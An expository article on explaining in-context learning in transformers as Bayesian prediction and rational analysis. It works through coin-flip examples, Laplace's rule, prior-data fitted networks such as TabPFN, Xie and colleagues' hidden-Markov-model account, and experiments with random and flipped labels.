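# Rational analysis and Bayesian accounts of in-context learning in transformers

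## In-context learning, Bayesian prediction and rational analysis

During in-context learning, a model adapts its predictions to its prompt, the text or other data a user gives it, while its weights stay fixed. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns a prompt into a prediction. These models are mostly transformers, the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. From a few examples in its prompt, a transformer can learn a translation rule, a labelling scheme or the bias of a coin, but it does not retain what it learned once the prompt is removed.

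Some accounts explain in-context learning as rational, meaning that the model predicts as an ideal learner would, given its training data and its limits. The ideal comes from Bayesian statistics, which prescribes how to revise probabilities given evidence. The style of explanation comes from psychology, where John R. Anderson introduced it in 1990 as rational analysis. The researcher works out the best response to an environment, then checks whether the behaviour fits.

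### Learning without a change of weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability. Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With base-two logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if the token's predicted probability was one half, three bits if it was one eighth, and infinite if it was zero, so log loss heavily penalises overconfidence.

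Nothing in that recipe mentions learning from examples. Yet a pretrained model can do something useful with a prompt like this one, which Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use as their illustration:

    hello -> bonjour
    thank you -> merci
    goodbye ->

A capable model continues with "au revoir", although neither "French" nor "translation" appears in the prompt. Two pairs are enough to indicate how the right side relates to the left, and the model applies the same relation to the third line. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt, where the "shots" are the worked examples.

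Prompts of this kind first drew attention to in-context learning, and most of the theory still concerns them. Lampinen and colleagues think the term should cover much more. On their definition, a sequence task elicits some form of in-context learning whenever the best possible predictor does better with the earlier context than it could from the current observation and its position in the sequence alone. (Including position excludes tasks where the correct output is the same sequence every time.) The definition covers remembering an item and reproducing it later, working out what "it" refers to when a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because it is too big, following written instructions, playing a role, and extending a time series. Some early studies had in effect already used this broader sense, since they measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on late tokens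 in a document than on early ones.

The Bayesian mathematics applies to in-context learning in the wide sense because it requires only a latent task, meaning a hidden rule or parameter that generated the sequence. This can be as simple as the bias of a coin or as complex as a rule of translation. Experiments tend to use simple tasks because the experimenter can write down the ideal answer for them.

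### The ideal prediction for a coin

Suppose that someone flips a coin ten times and gets seven heads. What probability should heads have on the next flip?

The obvious answer is the raw frequency, 0.70. The Bayesian answer takes longer, and Griffiths and Yuille (2006), in *Technical Introduction*, a primer written for psychologists, go through the steps. Call the coin's unknown probability of heads θ. A prior is a distribution over the possible values of θ before any flips; the simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The likelihood is the probability of the observed flips for a given θ, here θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data:

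    p(θ | 7 heads, 3 tails) = 1320 · θ⁷ · (1 − θ)³

The ideal learner predicts the next flip by averaging the chance of heads over all possible values of θ, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than choosing a single value. This average is called the posterior predictive, and for this coin it is (1 + 7)/(2 + 10) = 8/12, or about 0.67. The general formula under a uniform prior, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), is called Laplace's rule of succession. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the theorem with its conditions.

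The two answers differ because the raw frequency is the single bias that makes the ten flips most probable, while the posterior predictive averages over the posterior. The posterior also peaks at 0.7, but it is lopsided. A bias of 0.5 makes these ten flips about twice as probable as a bias of 0.9 does, although both are the same distance from 0.7, so averaging pulls the prediction down towards the middle. The formula is equivalent to adding two imaginary flips to the tally, one heads and one tails. These affect the prediction less as real flips accumulate. The posterior predictive is 0.696 at 70 heads in 100 flips and 0.6996 at 700 in 1,000, where the difference from the raw frequency is negligible for most purposes.

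With very little data, the choice between the raw frequency and the posterior predictive matters a great deal. After one flip that lands heads, the raw frequency gives heads a probability of 1, while the posterior predictive gives it 2/3. If the next flip lands tails, the log loss is infinite for the raw frequency and about 1.6 bits for the posterior predictive.

All of this assumed a uniform prior. Suppose the coin instead comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. Seven heads in ten flips then favour the second kind by 256 to 1, and the posterior predictive probability of heads rises to about 0.80, above the raw frequency of 0.7. Griffiths and Yuille represent a strong conviction that the coin is nearly fair with a prior equivalent to adding a thousand "virtual examples" of each side to the uniform prior. Under that prior, the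 same ten flips move the prediction only from 0.5 to 0.501.

So 0.67, 0.80 and 0.501 are all Bayesian answers to the same seven heads, and any other probability strictly between 0 and 1 is the Bayesian answer under some prior. Calling a prediction Bayesian is therefore not very informative unless we state the prior and the likelihood. Once we have stated them, the exact posterior predictive can serve as a Bayesian reference with which to compare a model.

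If heads and tails are the only two tokens, and a transformer is trained on many sequences, each from a coin with its own bias, then predicting the next token after ten flips is the problem above. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, call a transformer trained this way "Bayes-filtered". When data are generated by drawing a latent task from a prior and then drawing observations from that task, the posterior predictive minimises the expected log loss. A network with enough capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimisation would therefore reproduce it. No actual network meets those conditions, so how closely a trained transformer approximates the posterior predictive has to be measured.

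### Anderson's rational analysis

Psychologists had a method for comparing behaviour with an ideal long before transformers existed. Cognitive psychologists usually posited mental mechanisms and predicted behaviour from them. Anderson (1990), in *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, instead predicted behaviour from the structure of the environment to which cognition has adapted, and worked out this method for memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. He wrote in *Is human cognition adaptive?* that the predictions flow from the statistics of the environment and not from the assumed structure of the mind. Chater and Oaksford, in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, contrast this approach with the impression traditional cognitive science can give that the mind is a collection of rather arbitrary mechanisms with equally arbitrary limitations.

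The method has six steps:

1. State precisely what the goals of the system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on its computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal, given the first three steps.
5. Compare that behaviour with the empirical record.
6. If the predictions fail, revise and go round again.

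The last step is worrying because, as Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) observe in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, the programme has no stopping criterion. They note that this would trouble critics of rational models, but it should also trouble supporters, since an analyst who may revise the assumed environment after every failure can probably find one in which the behaviour was optimal. Independent evidence about the environment protects against this, but such evidence is scarce in psychology. Memory is one of the better cases. Anderson and Schooler found that words recur in *New York Times* headlines in a pattern similar to the one that the rational model of memory had assumed. This supports the assumption, though a newspaper is a distant stand-in for the environment in which human memory developed.

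Step 3 raises a different difficulty. Exact Bayesian averaging often requires far more computation than any brain or machine can do, so an unlimited ideal may be the wrong standard. Anderson allowed for limits, but mainly to justify approximations. For example, his model of categorisation takes objects one at a time and keeps a single grouping, whereas the ideal would average over every possible grouping. Griffiths and colleagues object that building the limit in at the start prevents researchers from comparing the model with the unlimited ideal or trying other approximations.

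Their alternative, resource-rational analysis, separates the problem from the limits on computation. The analyst first states the problem and its ideal solution without any limits, then specifies a family of algorithms that approximate the solution and a penalty for each elementary operation. The analyst then looks for the algorithm that is optimal under these limits, meaning the one that maximises the expected utility of the result minus the total penalty, and compares its behaviour with the data.

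Suppose an agent must bet on the eleventh flip of the coin, and heads has a probability of 2/3. With unlimited computation, it bets on heads every time and wins 67% of its bets. Now suppose the agent can only draw imaginary flips from the posterior predictive and bet with the majority, and each draw takes computation. With one draw, it bets on heads two thirds of the time and wins about 56% of its bets. Three draws raise this to 58%. If that gain isn't worth the extra computation, the agent does better to stop at one draw. Betting in proportion to the probabilities, which psychologists call probability matching, is then the better use of limited computation, although it would be a mistake if computation were unlimited. Griffiths and colleagues report that, as sampling requires more computation, the best strategy moves from maximising expected utility towards probability matching.

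Each resource limit an analyst adds is another assumption they can adjust in step 6, and by choosing the limits freely they could make many errors look like efficient uses of resources. Resource-rational analysis is therefore informative only to the extent that there are independent reasons for the limits it assumes.

David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, proposed three levels of analysis that show how explanations of this kind relate to explanations by mechanism. The computational level states what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level gives the representations and procedures that produce or approximate the solution, and the implementation level gives their physical realisation. For the coin, the posterior predictive of 8/12 belongs to the computational level. One algorithm for it keeps a running tally and applies Laplace's rule; another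 stores a long list of possible biases and reweights them after each flip. Their predictions are the same or nearly the same, so an observer cannot tell from the predictions alone which algorithm is running. In a transformer, the implementation level consists of weights and units. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models and places rational analysis at the computational level. Resource-rational analysis extends from that level towards the algorithmic one. Work on the lower two levels has had successes, but according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, it remains far from explaining everything these models do. This is one reason to want an explanation that doesn't depend on that work.

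### The six steps applied to a transformer

Rational analysis of a transformer can start from a known goal, because engineers specify the pretraining objective, which is to minimise the log loss on the next token. Psychologists studying human memory have to conjecture both its goal and the environment that shaped it. Ku and colleagues make this their main argument for starting at the computational level, since the training objective is the one thing about these systems that people understand well. However, the objective belongs to the training procedure, and it does not follow that the finished network pursues any goal.

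Researchers also know the environment in laboratory experiments. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences from coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely, and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every training sequence had a freshly drawn bias, so a network could not do well by memorising one coin. The sequences shared the kind of source and the prior over biases, and Feder and Urbanke knew both exactly because they had chosen them.

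Step 3 is less certain, because nobody has a list of a transformer's computational limits as they can of its training sequences. Feder and Urbanke's reference for the coins assumes no limits. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which explicitly applies Anderson's approach to in-context learning, assumes two. The first is that loss falls with the amount of training according to a power law, which sets how fast evidence from training can accumulate. The second is that networks favour simpler solutions. Other research on neural networks supports both assumptions, but the exact strength of each limit does not come from that research. Wurgaft and colleagues build the limits into a hierarchical Bayesian model with three free constants, which they fit to the predictions of the transformers they want to explain. Three constants are few for the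 range of conditions they cover, but the limits are still partly inferred from the transformers' behaviour.

The fourth step, deriving the optimum, is easy for coins. The optimum is Laplace's rule under the uniform prior and a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.8 under the two-point prior.

Feder and Urbanke found that both transformers followed their respective Bayesian references at every bias and sequence length tested. They also measured how much the right prior reduces loss. On the same test sequences, all from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the transformer trained on just those two biases had a total loss 2.293 bits lower over 256 predictions than the one trained on all biases. The difference between the two Bayesian references was 2.290 bits, and each figure had a standard error of 0.015. Learning only to track the frequency of heads would not have produced this agreement, because both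 networks were given the same frequencies and differed in what training had taught them to expect.

Aswadi and colleagues note that different priors and posteriors sometimes lead to identical predictions, so they tried to recover the distributions themselves. They trained a transformer on coin flips under a uniform prior, had it continue a prompt many times, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. If the transformer's predictions are consistent with one another as a Bayesian's would be, these shares behave like draws from its implicit posterior. For a prompt of 32 flips with 5 ones, the shares closely tracked the exact posterior. For an empty prompt, they closely tracked the uniform prior. Coin flips are about the easiest case, and success with them doesn't guarantee success with harder ones, but the result shows that the Bayesian description can hold for more than the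 next flip.

The sixth step also changes. If the coin transformers had failed, Feder and Urbanke could not have saved the account by assuming a different environment, because they had made the environment themselves. They would have had to attribute the failure to the network's capacity, its training or the Bayesian account itself. This removes the most notorious freedom in rational analysis, the choice of environment, but researchers can still choose which limits to assume. How much that remaining freedom matters depends on how one reads Wurgaft and colleagues' remark that the right question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, not whether it is. The remark is sound as advice to state one's assumptions, but it would bring back the old worry about rational analysis if researchers took it as permission to keep looking for assumptions until some set fits.

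The advantage is smaller for large language models. Their environment is an enormous collection of text, and nobody can write down the prior over latent tasks behind it. Ku and colleagues add that many leading models' training data are unavailable outside the companies that built them. Researchers are then in roughly Anderson's position, with a well-defined objective but an environment they have to guess at.

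Even so, the objective alone can yield a prediction that is not obvious. A system pretrained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text than when it is improbable, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues describe experiments by McCoy and others that support this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. With a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Much as with the coin, a prior pulls the answer towards what is usual, which reduces the loss on average but does harm when the evidence in the prompt already settles the matter.

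It is not obvious whether to call that pull toward 30 rational. A good predictor of text would have it, but 30 is still the wrong answer if the list has 29 letters. Whether it counts as rational depends on what exactly these accounts predict and for which models, where models depart from the ideal, and whether limits on computation can explain the departures without special pleading. It also depends on what "rational" means. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by ascribing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, also assumes rationality. A network can match Laplace's rule to within a hundredth of a bit, but it remains an open question whether that is the kind of rationality Dennett assumes.

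## Why training to predict sequences favours the Bayesian answer

A network trained on coin flips gets only sequences of flips and a penalty for predicting them badly. It is never given Bayes' rule or the bias of any coin. Counting a few sequences shows why this training still favours Laplace's rule over every other way of predicting.

### Counting three flips

Take 1,200 coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, and flip each coin three times. On average, the results are:

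    HHH  300      TTT  300
    HHT  100      TTH  100
    HTH  100      THT  100
    THH  100      HTT  100

HHH is three times as common as HHT because strongly biased coins tend to produce runs. Integrating over the bias θ gives a probability of ∫θ³ dθ = 1/4 for HHH and ∫θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/12 for HHT.

Of the 400 sequences that begin with HH, 300 continue with heads, so a model that only matches the frequencies in its training data gives heads a probability of 3/4. Laplace's rule gives the same answer, (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4, even though the tally contains no prior, posterior or estimate of any coin's bias.

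Coins with a high bias are more likely to land heads twice, so sampling overrepresents them among the 400 sequences by exactly the factor given by Bayes' rule. In the bag where half the coins have a bias of 0.2 and half a bias of 0.8, an average of 16 out of every 17 sequences that start with HH come from the 0.8 coins. The third flip then lands heads 13 times in 17, or about 76% of the time, which is the posterior predictive for that bag.

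In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a DeepMind report, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) use the coin to illustrate a general result. Their subject is meta-learning, which means training a system on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. They call training data of this kind "Bayes-filtered" because each item the network must predict has already passed through Bayes' rule, as just described. Aswadi and colleagues adapt this into the term "Bayes-filtered transformer", which covers any transformer trained to minimise log loss on such data, even one that predicts poorly.

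### The general derivation

Let P(x) be the probability that the training process produces the sequence x, and let Q(x) be the probability the model assigns to it. If the process first draws a latent task θ from a prior p(θ) and then draws the sequence from that task, P is a mixture, meaning an average over tasks:

    P(x) = ∫ P(x | θ) p(θ) dθ

The model's log loss on the whole sequence is −log Q(x). This is the sum of its losses on the individual items, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the ones before. The loss splits into two parts:

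    −log Q(x) = −log P(x) + log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Averaging both sides over the sequences that the process produces gives

    expected log loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the data, the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is the expected extra loss from predicting with Q when P is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts each item with its true conditional distribution given the items before it.

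For three flips of the evenly spread coins, the entropy is about 2.79 bits. A model that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 has an expected loss of 3 bits, and the extra 0.21 bits are its KL divergence. The first flip adds no extra loss because 1/2 is correct there. The second adds 0.08 bits and the third adds 0.13, because the model has ignored more evidence by then.

It remains to show that the true conditional distribution is the posterior predictive. The probability of the next item y after the sequence x is P(x, y)/P(x). Writing the numerator as a mixture and dividing gives

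    P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | θ, x) · [P(x | θ) p(θ) / P(x)] dθ

The expression in square brackets is the posterior probability of θ by Bayes' rule, so the integral is the posterior predictive.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result for datasets of inputs and outputs. Neither that proof nor the derivation above depends on the transformer architecture, and only the last step of the derivation uses latent tasks. Log loss favours the true conditional distribution whatever the data are, and that distribution is Bayesian in an interesting sense because of how the data were generated.

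### The premises

The derivation relies on four premises:

1. The training data are a mixture over latent tasks.
2. The prompt has a positive probability in training.
3. The model is expressive enough to represent the posterior predictive.
4. Training reaches the minimum of the expected loss.

If the data are not a mixture over latent tasks, the best model still predicts with the true conditional distribution, but its predictions don't involve a posterior over tasks. Any distribution over texts is trivially a mixture, because we can count the whole distribution as one task or each complete text as its own task, but neither choice explains anything about learning from examples. The mixture assumption is informative only if we have independent reasons to believe in the tasks. With coins we do, because the experimenter drew the biases. We also have a general reason when data are exchangeable,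 meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. As Aswadi and colleagues explain, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a randomly chosen distribution, which serves as the latent task. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, so for language models the mixture is a substantive hypothesis about how text arises.

The prompt needs a positive probability. Suppose every training coin has either two heads or two tails, so the prompt HT never occurs. The model's prediction after HT then has no effect on the expected loss, and Bayes' rule gives no answer because it would require dividing by P(HT) = 0. Müller and colleagues therefore limit their result to inputs for which the conditional distribution is defined. Similarly, training on sequences of 256 flips does not constrain what a network predicts for the 300th.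 The same problem arises for language models, whose users often write prompts unlike the training text.

A prompt may have positive probability and still be too rare for a network to learn the right prediction from that prompt alone. Under the uniform prior, any particular sequence of 20 flips with ten heads has a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. A table counting what followed each prompt would be empty or nearly empty for most prompts of this length. To predict well, a network must apply what it learned from other prompts, for example that only the numbers of heads and tails matter. The derivation gives the correct prediction for these prompts, but it does not explain why a network should generalise in a way that produces it.

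When the model is not expressive enough, training favours whichever predictor it can represent that has the smallest expected KL divergence from the truth. Suppose a model receives only the most recent flip, so it must give the same prediction after HH as after TH. In the table of 1,200 coins, 600 sequences have heads on the second flip, and 400 of these have heads on the third, so the model's best prediction is 2/3. That is too low after HH, where the right answer is 3/4, and too high after TH, where it is 1/2. It is still the Bayesian answer for someone who has seen a single head. Resource-rational analysis looks for errors like this, which are optimal given a limit. Not every limit will produce an error that is so easy to interpret.

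Finally, training may not reach the minimum, and Ortega and colleagues call assuming that it does "a very strong assumption". Real training takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample, and it can stall. If training falls short of the minimum, the derivation no longer determines what the model predicts, but the loss in excess of the entropy is still the KL divergence, which measures how far the model is from the Bayesian reference on average. This average can hide large errors on rare prompts. If a prompt comes up once in a thousand sequences and the model's loss there is 5 bits above the reference's, the average loss rises by only 0.005 bits.

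In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the account on several prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved much like the Bayes-optimal ones. The researchers also found that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of the training process, meaning that further training does not change them. Training from random weights may not reach such a fixed point, so the behavioural comparison was also needed.

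### Same predictions, different algorithms

Even if all four premises hold, the derivation stays at Marr's computational level and leaves the network's algorithm open.

The posterior predictive probability of heads is 1/2 after both HT and TH, and the correct predictions also match after any shared continuation. A network could enter the same internal state after both prompts, or it could keep them in separate states for the rest of the sequence and still give identical outputs. Ortega and colleagues describe trained predictors as state machines, with internal states and rules for moving between them as observations arrive. They note that training with different random seeds can produce different machines.

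Mikulik and colleagues compared the structure of trained and Bayes-optimal agents as well as their behaviour, using the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Roughly, one system simulates another if we can pair their internal states so that the pairs stay matched as both receive the same new observations. This held approximately between the trained agents and the Bayes-optimal ones. That is more than the derivation alone would lead us to expect, though the result concerns particular agents on particular tasks. It also doesn't show what operations the network uses to get from one state to the next.

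### Networks built to exploit the result

With language models, the Bayesian account comes after the fact, as an explanation of something the models already do. Müller and colleagues went in the other direction. They chose a prior first and then trained a transformer to approximate its posterior predictive. They call the result a prior-data fitted network. The training procedure repeats four steps:

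1. Draw a latent task from the prior, such as a random curve.
2. Generate a small dataset of inputs and outputs from that task, and hide some of the outputs.
3. Have the transformer predict the hidden outputs from the rest of the dataset.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the log loss.

After training, the user gives the transformer a real dataset and a new input as the prompt. The transformer predicts the output in a single pass with its weights fixed, so this is in-context learning from a dataset rather than text.

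The integral in the posterior predictive usually cannot be computed exactly, and the standard approximations require formulas for probability densities that can be hard to evaluate. Prior-data fitted networks are attractive because training them requires only a program that generates examples. For handwritten characters, Müller and colleagues used 55 lines of code that drew random straight lines, though they then trained the network further on real alphabets.

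They also removed the signal that normally marks each input's position in a transformer, because the order of the examples does not affect the posterior. For continuous outputs, they had the network predict a histogram, and they proved that a histogram with suitable bars can approximate any reasonably well-behaved density to any desired accuracy.

The derivation also gives a way to compare approximations when the exact answer is unknown. The entropy is the same for every method, so the method with the lowest expected loss is the closest to the posterior predictive. Müller and colleagues used this comparison with Gaussian processes, a common family of priors over curves. Their network nearly matched the exact formula that is available when the prior's settings are fixed. There is no exact formula when the settings are uncertain, but the network had a lower loss than two standard approximations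 and was more than 200 times as fast as either.

These comparisons all used data drawn from the prior, but real data may not follow it. Müller and colleagues tested a network on small real tables with 30 labelled rows each, using a prior made up of random neural networks. It had the best average rank of the methods they compared, but they had first tuned the prior on six other real datasets. Its success was therefore partly due to a well-chosen prior, and the derivation doesn't show how to choose one.

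The best-known descendant of this work is TabPFN, which predicts a missing column of a table, such as a diagnosis, from the other columns. Its prior generates artificial tables from structural causal models, which are networks of cause and effect among variables. *TabClustPFN* (2026), which extends the method to grouping unlabelled data, reports that TabPFN was pretrained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. The original version handled up to 1,000 rows. The current one, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), handles up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, reports that the current version ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark for such predictions.

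If that ranking is right, the prior must be useful for real tables. But the ranking doesn't show that the network computes the exact posterior predictive under that prior, and nobody has the exact answer to check it against. There is some reason to doubt that it does. *TabPFN-3* (2026), Prior Labs' report on the previous version, describes how the system averages its predictions over several reordered and transformed copies of the table. If order is irrelevant under the prior, an exact posterior predictive would be the same for every ordering, so averaging over orderings would gain nothing.

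TabPFN has more difficulty when the rows to be predicted differ systematically from the rows in the prompt, for instance when they come from a new hospital or a later year. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3.5 on a benchmark that includes such tables, and carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did better on them. These tables also tend to be larger, however, and TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives on tables of up to 100,000 rows. For this version, Prior Labs adjusted the synthetic prior towards tables whose rows fall into groups. The derivation would suggest this remedy, since training makes a network good at predicting data like those the prior generates. But the company also doubled the width of the network and changed how it encodes each cell, so the improvement over the previous version may not be due to the prior.

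## In-context learning as recognition of a task seen in training

Developers pretrain language models on documents, and few documents look like a list of worked examples. For the Bayesian derivation to explain few-shot prompts, documents must have latent tasks behind them, and a model that has learned to infer those tasks from documents must also be able to infer them from a prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, showed how both could be true in a simplified model of text. They start from a prompt like this:

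    Albert Einstein was German
    Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
    Marie Curie was

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gives the highest probability to "Polish". Documents rarely have this form, but many are short biographies, which tend to give a name, a nationality, and then an occupation. To predict the next word of a biography well, a model has to recognize that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues propose that the same ability explains the answer "Polish". On this account, the examples indicate which pattern from pretraining applies, rather than teaching the model a new rule.

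### Documents from hidden Markov models

Xie and colleagues call the latent task a concept, and each concept is a hidden Markov model. The model generates a chain of hidden states, where the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each state then produces a token with probabilities that depend only on that state. An observer sees only the tokens. In the biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and "nationality" could produce the token "German".

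A concept θ sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The generating process draws one θ from a prior p(θ) for each document, so the early part of a document is evidence about the rest. As in the coin case, the posterior predictive minimises expected log loss, and here it averages over concepts.

Suppose there are only two concepts, biography and staff directory, and they are equally common. In a biography, a nationality follows a name with probability 0.8 and an occupation with probability 0.2. In a staff directory, these probabilities are reversed. Each of the two complete lines in the prompt is then four times as likely in a biography as in a staff directory, and together they are 16 times as likely. The posterior predictive probability of a nationality after "Marie Curie was" is about 76%, the same as the probability of another head after a coin drawn from the bag of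 0.2 and 0.8 coins has landed heads twice.

### Why the joins matter

That calculation left out the line breaks. A few-shot prompt joins independent examples from one concept, θ*, with a delimiter such as a line break, and these joins make the whole prompt improbable as training text. In a biography, for example, an occupation usually follows "German", and another person's name hardly ever does. The standard theorems about posteriors converging on the truth do not cover data of this kind.

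Improbable joins cancel in Bayes' rule if they are equally improbable under every concept, but they are evidence for a wrong concept if they are less improbable under it. Suppose a line break after a nationality is twice as probable in the directory as in the biography. Each join then provides one bit of evidence for the directory, while each line of the prompt provides two bits for the biography. The biography gains a net one bit per example and leads by about 1,000 to 1 after ten examples. If the line break is instead eight times as probable in the directory, each join provides three bits for the directory, which leads by about 1,000 to 1 after ten examples. More examples then increase the directory's lead, because each one adds another join.

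What matters is therefore the balance of evidence within a single example. Xie and colleagues express this as a distinguishability condition, which must hold for every rival concept θ:

    KL₁(θ* ‖ θ) + KL₂(θ* ‖ θ) + … + KLₖ(θ* ‖ θ)  >  ε_start + ε_delim

Here k is the number of tokens in an example. KLⱼ is the expected KL divergence between the prompt's distribution for the j-th token and the rival's, given the earlier tokens of the example. The sum on the left is the average evidence that one example provides against the rival. For the biography it is 1.2 bits rather than two, because a fifth of the examples from that concept would have an occupation after the name, which favours the directory. On the right, ε_delim limits how far a delimiter can favour the rival, and ε_start limits the error from starting each example differently from training text.

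The rival concept's weight relative to θ* in the posterior predictive is exp(n · rₙ), where n is the number of examples and rₙ is the average log likelihood ratio per example. When the condition holds, rₙ is negative in the limit, so the weight shrinks exponentially and only θ* remains. By the theorem, as n goes to infinity, the model's top answer becomes the most probable answer under the prompt's concept, and no predictor can have a lower error rate.

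The guarantee covers only the model's top answer, not the probabilities it assigns, and doesn't specify the number of examples needed. It also assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, that θ* was among the training concepts, and that θ* gives every transition between states a positive probability. The hidden Markov model is less essential. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) derives in-context learning as Bayesian averaging from a more general model with a hidden concept, which includes Xie and colleagues' version as a special case.

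Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, because they add terms to the left side while the error terms stay the same. If a rival still fails the condition, its predictions must be close to those of θ*. Two further theorems show that, under additional assumptions, the resulting extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. All the tokens in an example, including those in the input, provide evidence about the concept, so an example can be useful even if its label is uninformative.

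### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a synthetic dataset with five equally likely concepts. The training set had 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each hidden state combined one of ten entities with one of ten properties, much like a person and a kind of fact about them, and a fixed table gave the token for each combination. The concepts differed only in how properties followed one another. The prompts had up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each.

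In Xie and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose with the number and length of examples. When they trained a transformer on a single concept, or on text with random transitions, adding examples did not help. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts. The recognition account predicts this failure, since nothing in training matched those prompts.

Larger transformers were more accurate. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens, accuracy rose from 60% with 4 layers to 81% with 12 and 85% with 16. The two larger networks had the same validation loss, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that size can improve in-context learning without reducing the loss. The evidence for this is thin, because the 95% intervals overlap and the 16-layer network was no better with a vocabulary of 150. The LSTM, an older kind of network, is a clearer example of better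 in-context learning without a lower loss. It reached 96% accuracy with a slightly higher loss than the larger transformers. Networks with similar losses can differ this much because few-shot prompts are so improbable as training text that they have little effect on the loss.

The order of the examples also affected accuracy. When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. GPT-3 is similarly sensitive to order. The theorem allows this because it concerns the limit of many examples. But Xie and colleagues scored the answers as right or wrong and did not compare the variation with that of the exact posterior predictive, so we can't tell how much of it an ideal predictor would also show.

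They also tested the effect of example length on GPT-3, using LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 69.8% with five examples of 200 to 300 characters and 70.7% with five examples about twice as long, even though the test passages were all short. The difference is in the predicted direction but small.

### Random and flipped labels

If examples mainly identify a task, false examples may do little harm. "Albert Einstein was Indian" still has a nationality after a name, so it favours the biography over the directory as much as the true sentence does. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported a similar effect in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave language models 16 examples of a task, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and 12 models (six networks, each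 with two ways of extracting an answer), performance mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points. Even labels that were always wrong often preserved over 90% of the benefit of having examples.

Other changes reduced performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the cases tested. When the prompt no longer paired inputs with labels, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models may ignore the rule in the prompt and rely on what they learned in pretraining. A Stanford AI Lab post combined these experiments with Xie and colleagues' theory and described in-context learning as "locating" a concept the model already has.

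Random labels had some large effects that the averages don't show. On a dataset of financial news, they lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. The theorem also assumes that the examples come from θ*, so it doesn't cover random labels. The experiments therefore support the general idea of task recognition more than they support the theorem.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used a harder test. It flipped every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative", and scored the answers against the ordinary labels. A model that followed the prompt would score well below 50%. Small models barely changed their answers, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped rule. Replacing the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar" also hurt small models much more than large ones.

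A Bayesian predictor could also follow a flipped rule, even though doing so looks like learning. Suppose that labels follow the rule 90% of the time, whether the rule is ordinary or flipped. Each flipped example multiplies the odds of the flipped rule by nine. Even if the prior probability of that rule is one in a million, it becomes more probable than the ordinary one after seven examples, and Lu and colleagues' prompts had 32. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that such adaptation is consistent with Bayesian learning. This is correct, but it is a weak claim without a stated prior.

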